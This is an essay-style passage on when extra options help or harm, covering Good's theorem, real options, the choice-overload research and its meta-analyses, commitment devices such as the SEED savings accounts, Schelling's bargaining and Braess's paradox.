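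Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models this choice for a firm thinking about adopting AI. A firm that waits can see how far the technology improves, but it learns nothing about using it in its own business. A pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns from it is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress can justify delaying full deployment when a system installed now would benefit little from later improvements. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the paper offers a model and numerical experiments rather than evidence of what firms have gained from pilots.

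**Someone who will act on the information.** The figure of 54 assumes that a bad project never goes ahead. Suppose instead that when the project turns out to be bad, someone stops it with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (60 − 32 × (1 − *q*)) = 0.9 × (28 + 32*q*).

This is more than 28 if *q* is above about 0.10. So even an unreliable decision-maker should wait in this case, because waiting reduces payoffs only slightly and each stop prevents a large loss. If waiting instead multiplies payoffs by 0.6, *q* has to be above about 0.58. The more a delay reduces payoffs, the more confident one needs to be that somebody will use the information it reveals.

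People can easily overestimate *q*. By the time the bad news arrives, the project may have staff, lenders and political sponsors who have reasons to dispute the news. The people who bear the burden of the delay may also not be the ones who later have to stop the project, as when one generation preserves an option for the next.

### Good's theorem

Waiting is worthwhile in the example only because it brings information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if an observation is free, a rational agent can expect to do at least as well by making it before choosing as by choosing straight away.

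Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer was criticising the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory, a horse's chance of winning given the name of its jockey is as correct as its chance given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good answered that people who bet on the second can expect to do at least as well as people who bet on the first. The logician Janina Hosiasson had given a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved a similar result in a note that went unpublished for decades, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

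Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. Suppose the US government wants to maximise the total income people have left after tax, and must choose one tax system for all fifty states. If it could choose a separate system for each state, the total could not be lower, because it could pick the best system for each state and could still use the same one everywhere. The states correspond to the possible results of an observation. Someone who looks before choosing can pick the best act for each result, and can still do the same thing whatever the result. The theorem is therefore closely related to the argument that an extra option cannot hurt, because looking first adds plans to those already available.

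Getting free information before deciding is strictly better than deciding without it only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a free study of the project in the worked example is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad. Building only after a favourable result is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 80 = 41.6, compared with 28 without the study. If the study is right only 60 per cent of the time, the project still has a positive average return after an unfavourable result, so the builder would go ahead either way and the study adds no value.

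The better study also shows why quasi-option value should not be compared on its own with the return from building now. If the study takes one period, waiting for it is worth 0.9 × 41.6 = 37.4, which is more than the 28 from building now. Subtracting the simple option value of 25.2 from 37.4 leaves a quasi-option value of 12.2. A builder who compared only this 12.2 with the 28 would wrongly build now.

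Ahmed and Salow list the assumptions of Good's theorem. Making the observation must require no money or time and forfeit no opportunities. It must not affect the events that determine whether the decision succeeds. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that when she learns a fact, she adopts the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that it was true. The first assumption fails for nearly every real delay. The theorem therefore shows only that the learning itself will not make matters worse on average, not that waiting to learn is worthwhile.

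There are counterexamples even when information is free. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a summary that reveals the villain. She would rather not, because knowing the ending would spoil the novel. The information changes how good one of her options is, which the proof does not allow.

Ahmed and Salow's own example is harder to dismiss. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance tells you the hand's position only to within one place. If it points to 53, you can tell only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you come to think the number is probably even. If the hand points to an even number, you come to think the number is probably odd. Suppose you can bet on odd or on even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar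 if it wins. Without looking, you would make neither bet. If you look, you will think one of them has a two in three chance of winning, buy it and lose.

This works only if you cannot tell exactly what your evidence is. If you could, you would know that the true number was the middle one of the three remaining. Many philosophers would deny that people can be unable to tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that if the theorem depends on settling this dispute, it is not the truism it appears to be. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

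For practical decisions, though, the most doubtful assumption is usually that people will respond well to the information they receive. An investor who knows that he sells in a panic after every alarming headline may do better not to read the news. Even when the information is free, it can leave him worse off because he does not choose the best option given what he has learned.

### When a series of decisions is not a real option

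Managers have applied real-options reasoning to research projects, trial products and new markets, where a firm can spend a little, see what happens, and then decide whether to spend more. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that investing in stages is not enough to create a real option. They focus on how the firm decides to stop.

A mining company that leases a site can drill a test hole and leave if the ore is below a certain grade. It knows in advance what it is testing, what its next investment would be, and which result should make it give up. A firm exploring a new technology often doesn't know these things. When its drug fails against one disease, its scientists may see promise in another, and when a product fails with households, the sales team may suggest hospitals. Some of these ideas will be good, so it is reasonable to consider them, but they give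 the firm a reason to continue after every disappointing result. Adner and Levinthal conclude that the more a firm's exploration changes the choices open to it, the less structured its decisions to abandon projects become. In the worked example, this would mean a lower *q*.

The firm could fix a budget, a deadline and a test of success before it starts. Fixing these makes stopping more likely, but Adner and Levinthal point out that it can also waste what the firm discovers along the way. Suppose a strict rule stops every bad project in the worked example but also stops 30 per cent of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 60 = 37.8. A lenient rule that lets every good project continue and stops only half of the bad ones gives 0.9 × (60 − 16) = 39.6. With these numbers, the firm does slightly better with the lenient rule.

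Several researchers responded to the article. In *Real options pricing and organizations*, Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) accept that biases can distort how managers use options. But they expect organisations to develop rules of thumb that counter these biases, because ignoring such investments would be so damaging. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics had treated the difficulty as a problem of implementation. They argued that an investment that gives access to a known set of further investments differs from an experiment that may uncover new ones, and that making projects easier to abandon has a strategic disadvantage.

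The argument about rules of thumb gives some reason to trust firms that have survived long enough to learn when to stop, but less reason to trust a government department, which can keep a failing project going for years without a competitor taking its place.

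## What it costs to choose among many options

The calculations so far have left out the burden of choosing. The woman at the canteen compares her dishes without effort, and the builder picks the better course as soon as the facts are in. Real choices take time, and people can find them unpleasant. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the idea that this burden can grow until having more options leaves someone worse off. Barry Schwartz made the idea famous in *The Paradox of Choice* (2004), where he argued that beyond some point, more choice wears people down.

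### How extra options might do harm

The simplest cost is the effort of searching. Suppose a shopper wants a jacket. Each jacket is equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100 to her, and trying one on takes £1 worth of her time. The best of *n* jackets is then worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. If she tries on every jacket, she ends up about £80 better off in a shop with six, £81 in a shop with nine, and £72 in a shop with 24. But she can stop after nine in the largest shop, which makes it as good for her as the shop with nine.

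The effort of searching harms a sensible shopper only if the new options make the good ones harder to find. If a shop mixes 90 children's jackets with ten adult ones, all unlabelled, a shopper who wants an adult jacket has to handle about ten jackets for each one that might fit. A sign showing which jackets are for adults would save her most of that effort.

Having more options can lead to more regret after the choice is made. If it rains on their holiday, a family that turned down thirty others has more alternatives to think about than a family that turned down one. Several of the thirty were probably good, so the family may regret their decision even if it was sound.

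Having many options can also raise expectations. Someone choosing from three restaurants hopes for a decent dinner, while someone choosing from three hundred may expect a perfect one. If both get a decent dinner, only the second is disappointed, because she compares it with the dinner she expected. She can be disappointed without regretting any particular restaurant she passed over.

Dworkin's point about responsibility also applies to how people judge themselves, since having more options can lead them to blame themselves for a bad result. Parents can blame the council if the only school in town is bad, but they may blame themselves if they chose it from ten. People who habitually blame themselves when things go wrong are more likely to become depressed, and Schwartz suggested that growing choice might help explain rising depression.

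People may also fail to choose at all, which can harm them much more than a slightly worse choice would. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) cites a study of American companies' pension plans in which fewer employees joined any plan when their company offered more plans. This is only a correlation, and companies with many plans may differ in other ways. Putting off a decision can also be sensible if one expects to learn more or see better offers.

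### The jam experiment

Most of the experiments followed one that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop, sometimes with six exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any of the brand's jams.

The table with 24 jams attracted more people. But among the 249 shoppers in the analysis, 30 per cent of those who had seen six jams used the coupon to buy a jar, compared with 3 per cent of those who had seen 24.

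Iyengar and Lepper also measured satisfaction, since a shopper who leaves without jam is not necessarily unhappy. They had people choose from either six or 30 exotic chocolates. People with 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it more difficult and frustrating, and they rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people with six. When the researchers offered to pay them in chocolates instead of money, 12 per cent of people with 30 options accepted, compared with 48 per cent of people with six.

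Researchers usually pick unfamiliar products so that nobody can go straight to an old favourite. This is a sensible way to look for the effect, but it makes the results a poor guide to ordinary shopping. The results have also been hard to repeat. Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in an upscale German supermarket and found almost no difference. Greifeneder found none with chocolates, and an attempt with jelly beans also failed.

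### What an average of zero can hide

Scheibehenne and colleagues put 50 published and unpublished experiments on a common scale by dividing the difference between the large-choice and small-choice groups in each experiment by the spread of individual results. Positive numbers indicate overload, and negative numbers mean that people did better with more options. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The jam experiment scored 0.77 and the chocolate experiment 0.88. Across 63 comparisons with 5,036 participants, the average was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

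The results varied more than chance would explain. The true effects had an estimated variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they follow a bell curve around their average of 0.02, as the model assumes, about 30 per cent of situations produce overload of more than 0.2, about 26 per cent produce a benefit of more than 0.2, and the remaining 44 per cent fall in between.

That may exaggerate the variation. Without the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at practically zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared, although dropping the extremes makes any set of results look more alike. Published experiments also scored 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured the surprising result.

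Several researchers compared an easier version of a choice with a harder one. The table gives the effect of offering more options in each version, using data that Scheibehenne and colleagues assembled.

| Product | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | One feature listed: −0.12 | Six features listed: 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Four features listed: −0.28 | Nine features listed: 0.54 |
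| Chocolates | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |
| Chocolates | Chooser has an ideal in mind: −0.36 | Chooser has none: 0.72 |
| Coffee | Familiar to the chooser: 0.09 | Unfamiliar: 0.64 |

These groups were small, with at most 80 people in each and only 21 in each of the two used to test time pressure. Still, the difference was in the same direction every time.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed the literature again and found a significant overall effect once they took such conditions into account. They group the conditions under four headings:

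- Decision task difficulty: how hard the choice is to carry out, for instance because time is short or each option has many features.
- Choice set complexity: how the options compare by the chooser's own standards. Choosing is easy if one is clearly the best.
- Preference uncertainty: how far she already knows what she likes.
- Decision goal: whether she has to pick something or is only looking around.

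In 2010, the same three researchers had objected to the earlier average. Many experiments include one condition designed to produce overload and another designed to produce the opposite, so averaging the two cancels out the difference the experimenters were looking for.

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014) agreed, and analysed the harmful and beneficial results separately. They used p-curve, a method they had developed to correct for journals' preference for statistically significant results. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. The *p*-values of significant results tend to bunch near zero if there is a real effect, and spread evenly between zero and 0.05 if there is none.

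More choice did harm in 23 of the results. Thirteen of these were significant, but only two of the 13 had *p*-values below 0.01. The p-curve estimate of the true harm was 0.07, too uncertain to rule out effects that would matter in practice. More choice did good in 31 results. Only seven of these were significant, but four of the seven had *p*-values below 0.01, and the p-curve correction increased the estimated benefit. The three researchers concluded that more choice does good under some predictable conditions, and that the evidence could not settle whether it also does harm under others.

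Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure*, argue that p-curve's tests lack the properties claimed for them. Their criticism may not fully apply here, because it concerns tests of whether a set of studies contains a real effect, while the reanalysis used p-curve to estimate the size of an effect. Regardless of that criticism, an estimate from 13 *p*-values is not very secure.

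Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that overload is real and that the usual experiment is badly suited to finding it. Suppose satisfaction rises until there are 15 options and then falls at the same rate. An experiment comparing 6 options with 24 would find no difference, because both are equally far from the peak, even though both groups would have been happier with 15. The same experiment would find overload if the peak were at 10, and would find that more is better if it were at 20. They argue that the pattern of conflicting results would be likely only if satisfaction has such a peak and the peak moves from one situation to another. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for such a curve and not found one, but they fitted a single curve to all the experiments, which could easily miss peaks in different places.

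### A much larger experiment online

Xiaoyang Long and colleagues (2024) tested smaller ranges on far more people. They worked with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which employed four of the eight researchers. For two months in 2020, shoppers who asked a seller about a product and did not buy within five minutes received a message showing that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people saw the message, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. They were most likely to click and to buy when it showed two products. Both rates fell when it showed three or four, and fell further for expensive goods. About two-thirds of the drop in purchases came from shoppers being deterred from starting a new search.

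The researchers think these shoppers may have expected to regret their choice. Comparing three products takes little work, which gives this explanation some support, but the extra products may instead have reopened a decision the shopper had nearly made. With 1.6 million people, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. The experiment also measured sales, and a shopper who leaves without a lipstick may be no worse off.

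None of this gives a government much reason to reduce choice in general. If a cap on the number of pension funds helps half of employees and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero, but half of them are still worse off. A better policy would change the conditions that make choosing hard, for instance by giving people more time or listing fewer features. That requires knowing beforehand where overload will occur, and Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify a condition that reliably produces it. Sorting products into categories helped in one experiment with coffee, but most of the experiments that found no overload had not sorted their products.

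Shops have tried cutting their ranges too. Sales rose in some cases, but in many they fell or stayed the same.

### Schmidt's argument for more choice

Schmidt applies this research to a debate about whole societies. The Sufficiency View holds that well-off people in rich countries already have about enough choice, and it has three versions. In the strong version, a society with more than enough choice has reason to reduce it. In the medium version, it has no reason to add more. In the weak version, it has at most a very weak reason to add more when this would mean giving up something else. Schmidt himself holds that expanding choice remains important far beyond today's level, a view he calls Liberal Optimism.

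The two sides disagree about the non-specific value of more choice, not about the worth of any particular product. Both can give priority to people who have little choice now, so the dispute is not about who should come first.

Schmidt gives several reasons for valuing choice. People need to look around before they commit to a house or a career. They can try out ways of living, and others can learn from the results. They express themselves through what they choose, and people with different tastes can each get what suits them. He sees no nearby point at which most of these reasons stop applying, so he asks critics to show that extra choice does enough harm to outweigh them.

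Schmidt thinks overload research, which looks like the best evidence of such harm, falls well short of establishing it. The effects are too inconsistent, and most experimenters measure how people feel only shortly after a single decision. Schwartz complained that a shop had so many styles of jeans that buying a pair could take all day. But he can buy the same style again, so a small improvement may be worth the effort over several pairs. A student who spends a hard year comparing careers may have forty years to benefit from a slightly better one. Most of the experiments also concern consumer goods, and people's reactions to jam are weak evidence about whether they have too much freedom in whom they marry or where they live.

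Schwartz also cited trends across whole societies. Schmidt replies that depression rates outside the United States were mostly stable before the pandemic, and that the apparent American rise may reflect measurement problems. Happiness has stayed flat in the United States but has risen in most other countries with data. Several studies find that each doubling of national income goes with a similar increase in life satisfaction, even in rich countries, although the economist Richard Easterlin disputes that this holds over longer periods.

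Schmidt's most direct evidence is a study of 56 countries in which Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found that happiness rose with people's sense of having free choice and control over their lives. This supports him less than it seems to, because a person overwhelmed by her options might well report little control and so be counted as having little freedom of choice. Happiness may also make people feel more in control. The finding is good evidence that living in a free and tolerant society is valuable, but it is weak evidence on whether that society should have more options than it has.

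He then asks what somebody in 1982, when Dworkin's article appeared, would have thought was enough choice. Northern Europeans then lived shorter lives than now, had incomes 40 to 45 per cent lower, and faced stricter expectations about gender and sexuality. If they had said they had enough choice, they would have been wrong, and we could be making the same mistake. A critic could answer that longer lives and greater tolerance are good for reasons other than the choice they bring, and that the example doesn't show that extra choice itself made people better off.

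Another of his arguments starts from a survey that asked people, mostly Americans, at random moments whether they would like to skip to the end of what they were doing. They wanted to skip about 40 per cent of their day, and wanted to skip work 69 per cent of the time. They thought that someone living a good life would want to skip no more than 15 per cent of the day. If technology or higher incomes freed people from some of what they wanted to skip, they would have more time to use as they liked. I find this argument the more persuasive of the two, because free time is useful for almost any purpose.

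Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Michael Blake defend a version of the Sufficiency View based on autonomy instead of happiness. They hold that leading one's own life requires an adequate range of options and no more. Schmidt responds with the example of a dancer who already knows exactly what she wants. If she wins the lottery and no longer needs a wage, her aims are no more her own than before, but she is much better able to live by them.

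### Who organises the options

Schmidt argues that people overloaded with options often need them better organised, not fewer of them. Amazon sells around 75 million products in the United States. If customers had to click through them one at a time, they would have far less real choice than they do now, because being able to find an option is part of having it. He adds that people can have the option of not choosing. Someone facing hundreds of health-care plans gains another option if she can ask an expert to pick out a few good ones. Similarly, an employer can enrol staff in a pension by default and let them opt out or choose another fund.

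All these remedies depend on somebody having a reason to organise the options well. Schmidt argues that markets often provide one, since Amazon would not last long without categories and a search function. But he concedes that companies sometimes profit from arranging options badly for their customers. A shop benefits when customers find something to buy, even if it isn't the best value. A phone company may earn more by offering forty tariffs that can't be compared than by offering four clear ones.

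Asking an expert has the same weakness if the insurers pay the expert's commission. How well a default pension fund serves employees depends on why the employer picked it, and many employees will never check.

Schmidt's reply about long-run benefits also depends on sellers, though less obviously. Schwartz's search for jeans is worth the effort only if the shop still stocks them next year. Schmidt acknowledges in a footnote that when sellers keep replacing the options a person prefers, she has to keep searching. The student choosing a career is less exposed to this, because no seller can withdraw medicine as a career to make her search again.

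The weak experimental results do not depend on anyone's incentives, but they provide little evidence about markets where sellers gain from confusion, because the researchers who laid out pencils and chocolates were not trying to steer anyone to a bad choice. Schmidt's arguments from 1982 and from the limits of consumer experiments largely avoid this problem because they concern how much choice a society should aim for, not how a particular seller presents it.

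Schmidt's account of freedom includes being able to find and understand one's options, so he could say that forty tariffs that customers cannot compare offer less choice than they appear to. A regulator who made the company replace the forty with four clear ones might then increase its customers' freedom of choice, which would give a liberal optimist a reason to support the shorter list.

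## When a person gains by having fewer options

The everyday argument for having more options assumes that a person chooses well from whatever options she has, and that nobody else reacts to what she could choose. When either assumption fails, she can have good reason to want an option removed, even if she understands it perfectly and could refuse it immediately. A person makes a commitment when she gives up an option in order to change how her later self or other people will act.

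### Temptation

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asks them to let him go. When he hears the song, he begs them to untie him, but they row on. He survives because he cannot act on what he wants at that moment.

Since Robert Strotz in the 1950s, economists have often modelled such a person as a series of selves with different preferences, in which the earlier selves try to restrain the later ones. On this view it is hard to say whether commitment makes him better off, because the rope helps the Ulysses who planned the voyage but stops the one who hears the song from getting what he wants. The same problem applies to the woman who keeps biscuits out of her cupboard.

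Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone whose preferences stay the same but who finds temptation costly. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, and she knows that at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. Let *u*(*a*) stand for how good dish *a* is by her morning standards, and *t*(*a*) for how tempting it is at lunchtime. She then eats the dish with the highest *u* + *t*, and a menu *S* is worth

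*V*(*S*) = the largest *u*(*a*) + *t*(*a*) in *S*, minus the largest *t*(*a*) in *S*.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *t* = 1, and the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *t* = 5. If the menu has both, she eats the vegetarian dish, because its *u* + *t* is 11 and the hamburger's is 9. But the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6 to her.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | Vegetarian dish | 10 |
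| Both | Vegetarian dish | 6 |
| Hamburger only | Hamburger | 4 |

She eats the same lunch from the first two menus, but having to resist the hamburger makes the menu with both dishes worth 4 less to her. She would therefore rather go to a vegetarian restaurant, even though she is certain she would resist. If the hamburger's *t* were 9 instead of 5, she would give in, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

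The main axiom behind this model is set betweenness. If set *A* is at least as good as set *B*, then the combined set is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. Unlike the indirect-utility criterion, this axiom allows the combined set to be worse than *A*, as it is for the woman at lunch.

The axiom also rules out the value of flexibility. The woman at the canteen valued an open booking at 9, more than either fixed booking, so anyone who is both tempted and unsure of her future mood can violate set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations could also add up, making crisps and chocolate together worse than either alone, but they leave out such cases to keep the model simple. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) object that set betweenness excludes plausible kinds of temptation.

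Gul and Pesendorfer say that their decision-maker is unambiguously better off without the temptation, whereas in Strotz's model removing an option can never be a clear gain. But they note that the two models predict the same behaviour when temptation is overwhelming. We therefore cannot tell from watching her give in to the hamburger which model is right, or whether taking it away would help her or only the person she was that morning.

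In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky gives another reason to think that refusing an option can harm a person. He recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or were never offered one. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing results of this kind, so it is doubtful that each refusal uses up a general stock of willpower. Refusing can still be unpleasant, though, and the hamburger example depends only on that. Yudkowsky imagines a Devil who makes someone miserable just by offering her deals that she never accepts. He doesn't conclude that governments should generally ban temptations, and he doubts that people are wise enough to decide when to withhold a choice from others.

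### Addictive options

What someone chooses now affects what she can choose later. Suppose a woman of twenty can buy an addictive drug. If she becomes dependent on it, at thirty she may no longer have the savings to travel or the record of steady work to train as a nurse. Even a day without the drug, which was once easy for her, would now bring on withdrawal. Making the drug unavailable to her at twenty removes one option but may preserve many later ones. Someone who values choice for its own sake could therefore support removing it without claiming that the drug is bad in any other way.

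This argument applies only to people who would have become dependent. If 100 people can buy the drug and five of them become dependent, a ban takes an option from all 100 but leaves those five with more choices later. Whether that increases choice overall depends on how much the five would have lost, so the case for a ban is much stronger for heroin than for coffee. Some casinos let gamblers put themselves on a list of people the staff must turn away. This removes the option only from those who ask, but a gambler who wrongly believes he can stop whenever he likes will not ask.

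### A savings account with a lock

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether people would accept a restriction on themselves without compensation. They surveyed 1,777 present and former clients of the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank then visited a randomly chosen 710 of them to offer a new account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits). It visited some of the others to encourage them to save, without offering the account, and did not visit the rest, who served as a control group.

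Clients who opened a SEED account chose a date or an amount and could withdraw nothing until they reached it. The bank made exceptions only for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. The account paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary account. Since an ordinary account allowed everything that SEED did and early withdrawals as well, anyone who believed that options never hurt would have no reason to open a SEED account.

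Even so, 202 people opened an account. Before the offer, the researchers had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos today and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5 per cent were more patient about the distant choice than about the near one. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, which suggests that the lock was part of what attracted them. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

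After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This average includes people who turned the account down. The difference was 411 pesos, then about $8, or 2.7 per cent of an average household's monthly income. The researchers also counted savings in ordinary accounts at the same bank, so the increase was not just money moved from those accounts.

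The average hides large differences among clients. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, points out that half of the SEED clients made no deposit after the first, and that only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within a year. John also ran an experiment with 913 people in the Philippines. A randomly chosen half could open an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for failing to keep them up. Clients set the penalty themselves, and it went to charity. Compared with a control group, average bank savings rose by 585 pesos among people offered this account, and by 148 pesos among others offered an account that only restricted withdrawals.

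But 55 per cent of the clients with regular deposits defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. About 80 per cent of clients had chosen the lowest penalty allowed. John argues that many of them knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how strong a penalty they needed. John also cites an experiment in which Filipino smokers could deposit money that they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66 per cent of those who accepted it failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average.

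A commitment account is itself an extra option, and many of the people who took one would probably have done better without it. The account could protect them from bad decisions only if they first made a good decision about the account itself.

An account like this can also protect a saver from other people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods that women tended to choose, such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances, when offered a SEED account in their own name. One possible reason is that a husband gains nothing by demanding money that his wife cannot withdraw.

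### When an opponent knows what you can do

The economist Thomas Schelling based a theory of bargaining on the idea that a person can gain by having fewer options. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who hoped to frighten it away must expect a fight and may decide not to attack. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls continually seeing the idea confirmed during his years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. A negotiator can hold firm more easily if the law forbids him to concede and the other side knows it.

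In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) applies the same reasoning to extortion. A rich person might escape it by having a court impound her assets, since nobody gains by threatening someone who cannot pay. Suppose a kidnapper decides whether to seize a woman, who then decides whether to pay a ransom. Her payoff comes first in each cell, and his second.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
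|---|---|---|
| He kidnaps her | −50, 40 | −100, −10 |
| He leaves her alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If he kidnaps her, she will pay, because losing 50 is better than losing 100. He foresees this, so he kidnaps her. Now suppose she can no longer pay, and he knows it. He would lose 10 by kidnapping her, so he leaves her alone. Losing the option to pay has raised her payoff from −50 to 0.

The everyday argument would be right if the kidnapper's action were fixed. Once he has seized her, being able to pay saves her 50. The option harms her because it gives him a reason to seize her. The freeze therefore helps only if he learns of it in time. If he seizes her without knowing about it, she loses 100 instead of 50. With these numbers, she gains on average only if he is more likely than not to hear of it beforehand. He must also believe it, because if he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that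 she can still pay, he will kidnap her anyway.

A law against paying ransom could protect a whole population in this way. Schelling mentions that England once severely punished people for paying off pirates who raided its coast. But a family whose son is already captive has a strong reason to break such a law, and the law will not deter pirates who expect families to pay anyway.

The secret ballot works more reliably because voters cannot prove how they voted. Someone who threatens a voter cannot tell whether she obeyed, so the threat is pointless. This hurts voters who wanted to sell their votes but helps those who feared intimidation.

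People who are not enemies can also react badly to an option. A reader commenting on *Harmful Options* suggests that some couples want a prenuptial agreement but would rather be required to sign one, because if one partner chooses it, the other may be angry. A similar concern is that other people's reactions may put pressure on patients who are offered assisted dying.

Commitment can also win a better price. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale then has to take it. But if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, and both are worse off than if neither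 could make a commitment.

### A road that slows everyone down

The kidnapper tries to exploit his victim's option, but an option can also leave everybody worse off when each person is only trying to get to work. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a case in a 1968 paper, which appeared in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005).

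Futility Closet's *Braess’ Paradox* (2016) gives a simple version in which 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes. The drivers split equally between the two routes, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

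Now the council builds a road from A to B that takes no time. Even with every driver on it, the narrow road to A takes only 40 minutes, so each driver prefers it to the 45-minute road to B. At A, she crosses to B and takes the other narrow road, which also takes at most 40 minutes. Everyone does the same, and each journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

Any driver can still ignore the new road, but one who does so alone takes 85 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL, a mathematics group at Heidelberg University. Her old route still includes a narrow road that everyone else is using. If all the drivers went back to the old routes, each would save 15 minutes. But any one of them could then get to work in about 40 minutes by using the new road, so a voluntary agreement to avoid it would be hard to keep.

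The new link's effect depends on the number of drivers. With these roads, it helps everyone if there are fewer than 3,000 and slows everyone down if there are between 3,000 and 9,000. With more than 9,000, nobody has a reason to use it. The example shows that a new road can slow drivers down even though each is free to ignore it, but it is not a reason to oppose new roads in general.

### The ability to commit is an option too

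A defender of more options can reply that most of these people gained from an extra option, the ability to commit. Ulysses had a rope and a crew who would ignore his later orders. If the woman in the ransom example can have her assets frozen beforehand, as well as pay or refuse, she chooses the freeze and gets 0, which is better than she does when she can only pay or refuse.

Suppose that a person with a set of options *S* can first give up any of them, permanently and without penalty. Let *W*(*T*) be how well things turn out for her if she keeps only the set *T*. Her position is then worth the largest *W*(*T*) among all the sets she could keep. Adding an option to *S* leaves all of those sets available, so it cannot make her position worse, as long as she chooses the best set to keep and other people respond only to that set.

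Schelling gives good evidence that the ability to commit is valuable. Law textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because its promise to repay would mean little. Schelling also considers a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet but has no way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence. Without such a commitment, the prisoner's freedom to go to the police could keep the kidnapper from releasing him.

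This reply supports a weaker claim than it may seem to, because a commitment works only if the person cannot undo it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a little money to cancel the bet, and the buyer would then have to bargain as before. A SEED client who had chosen a target amount could in theory borrow the missing money for five minutes and empty the account, although Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did. The defender can therefore claim that more options are guaranteed to do no harm only if they include a reliable way to give some up. Extra options often help without one, but someone has to check whether they do in the case at hand.

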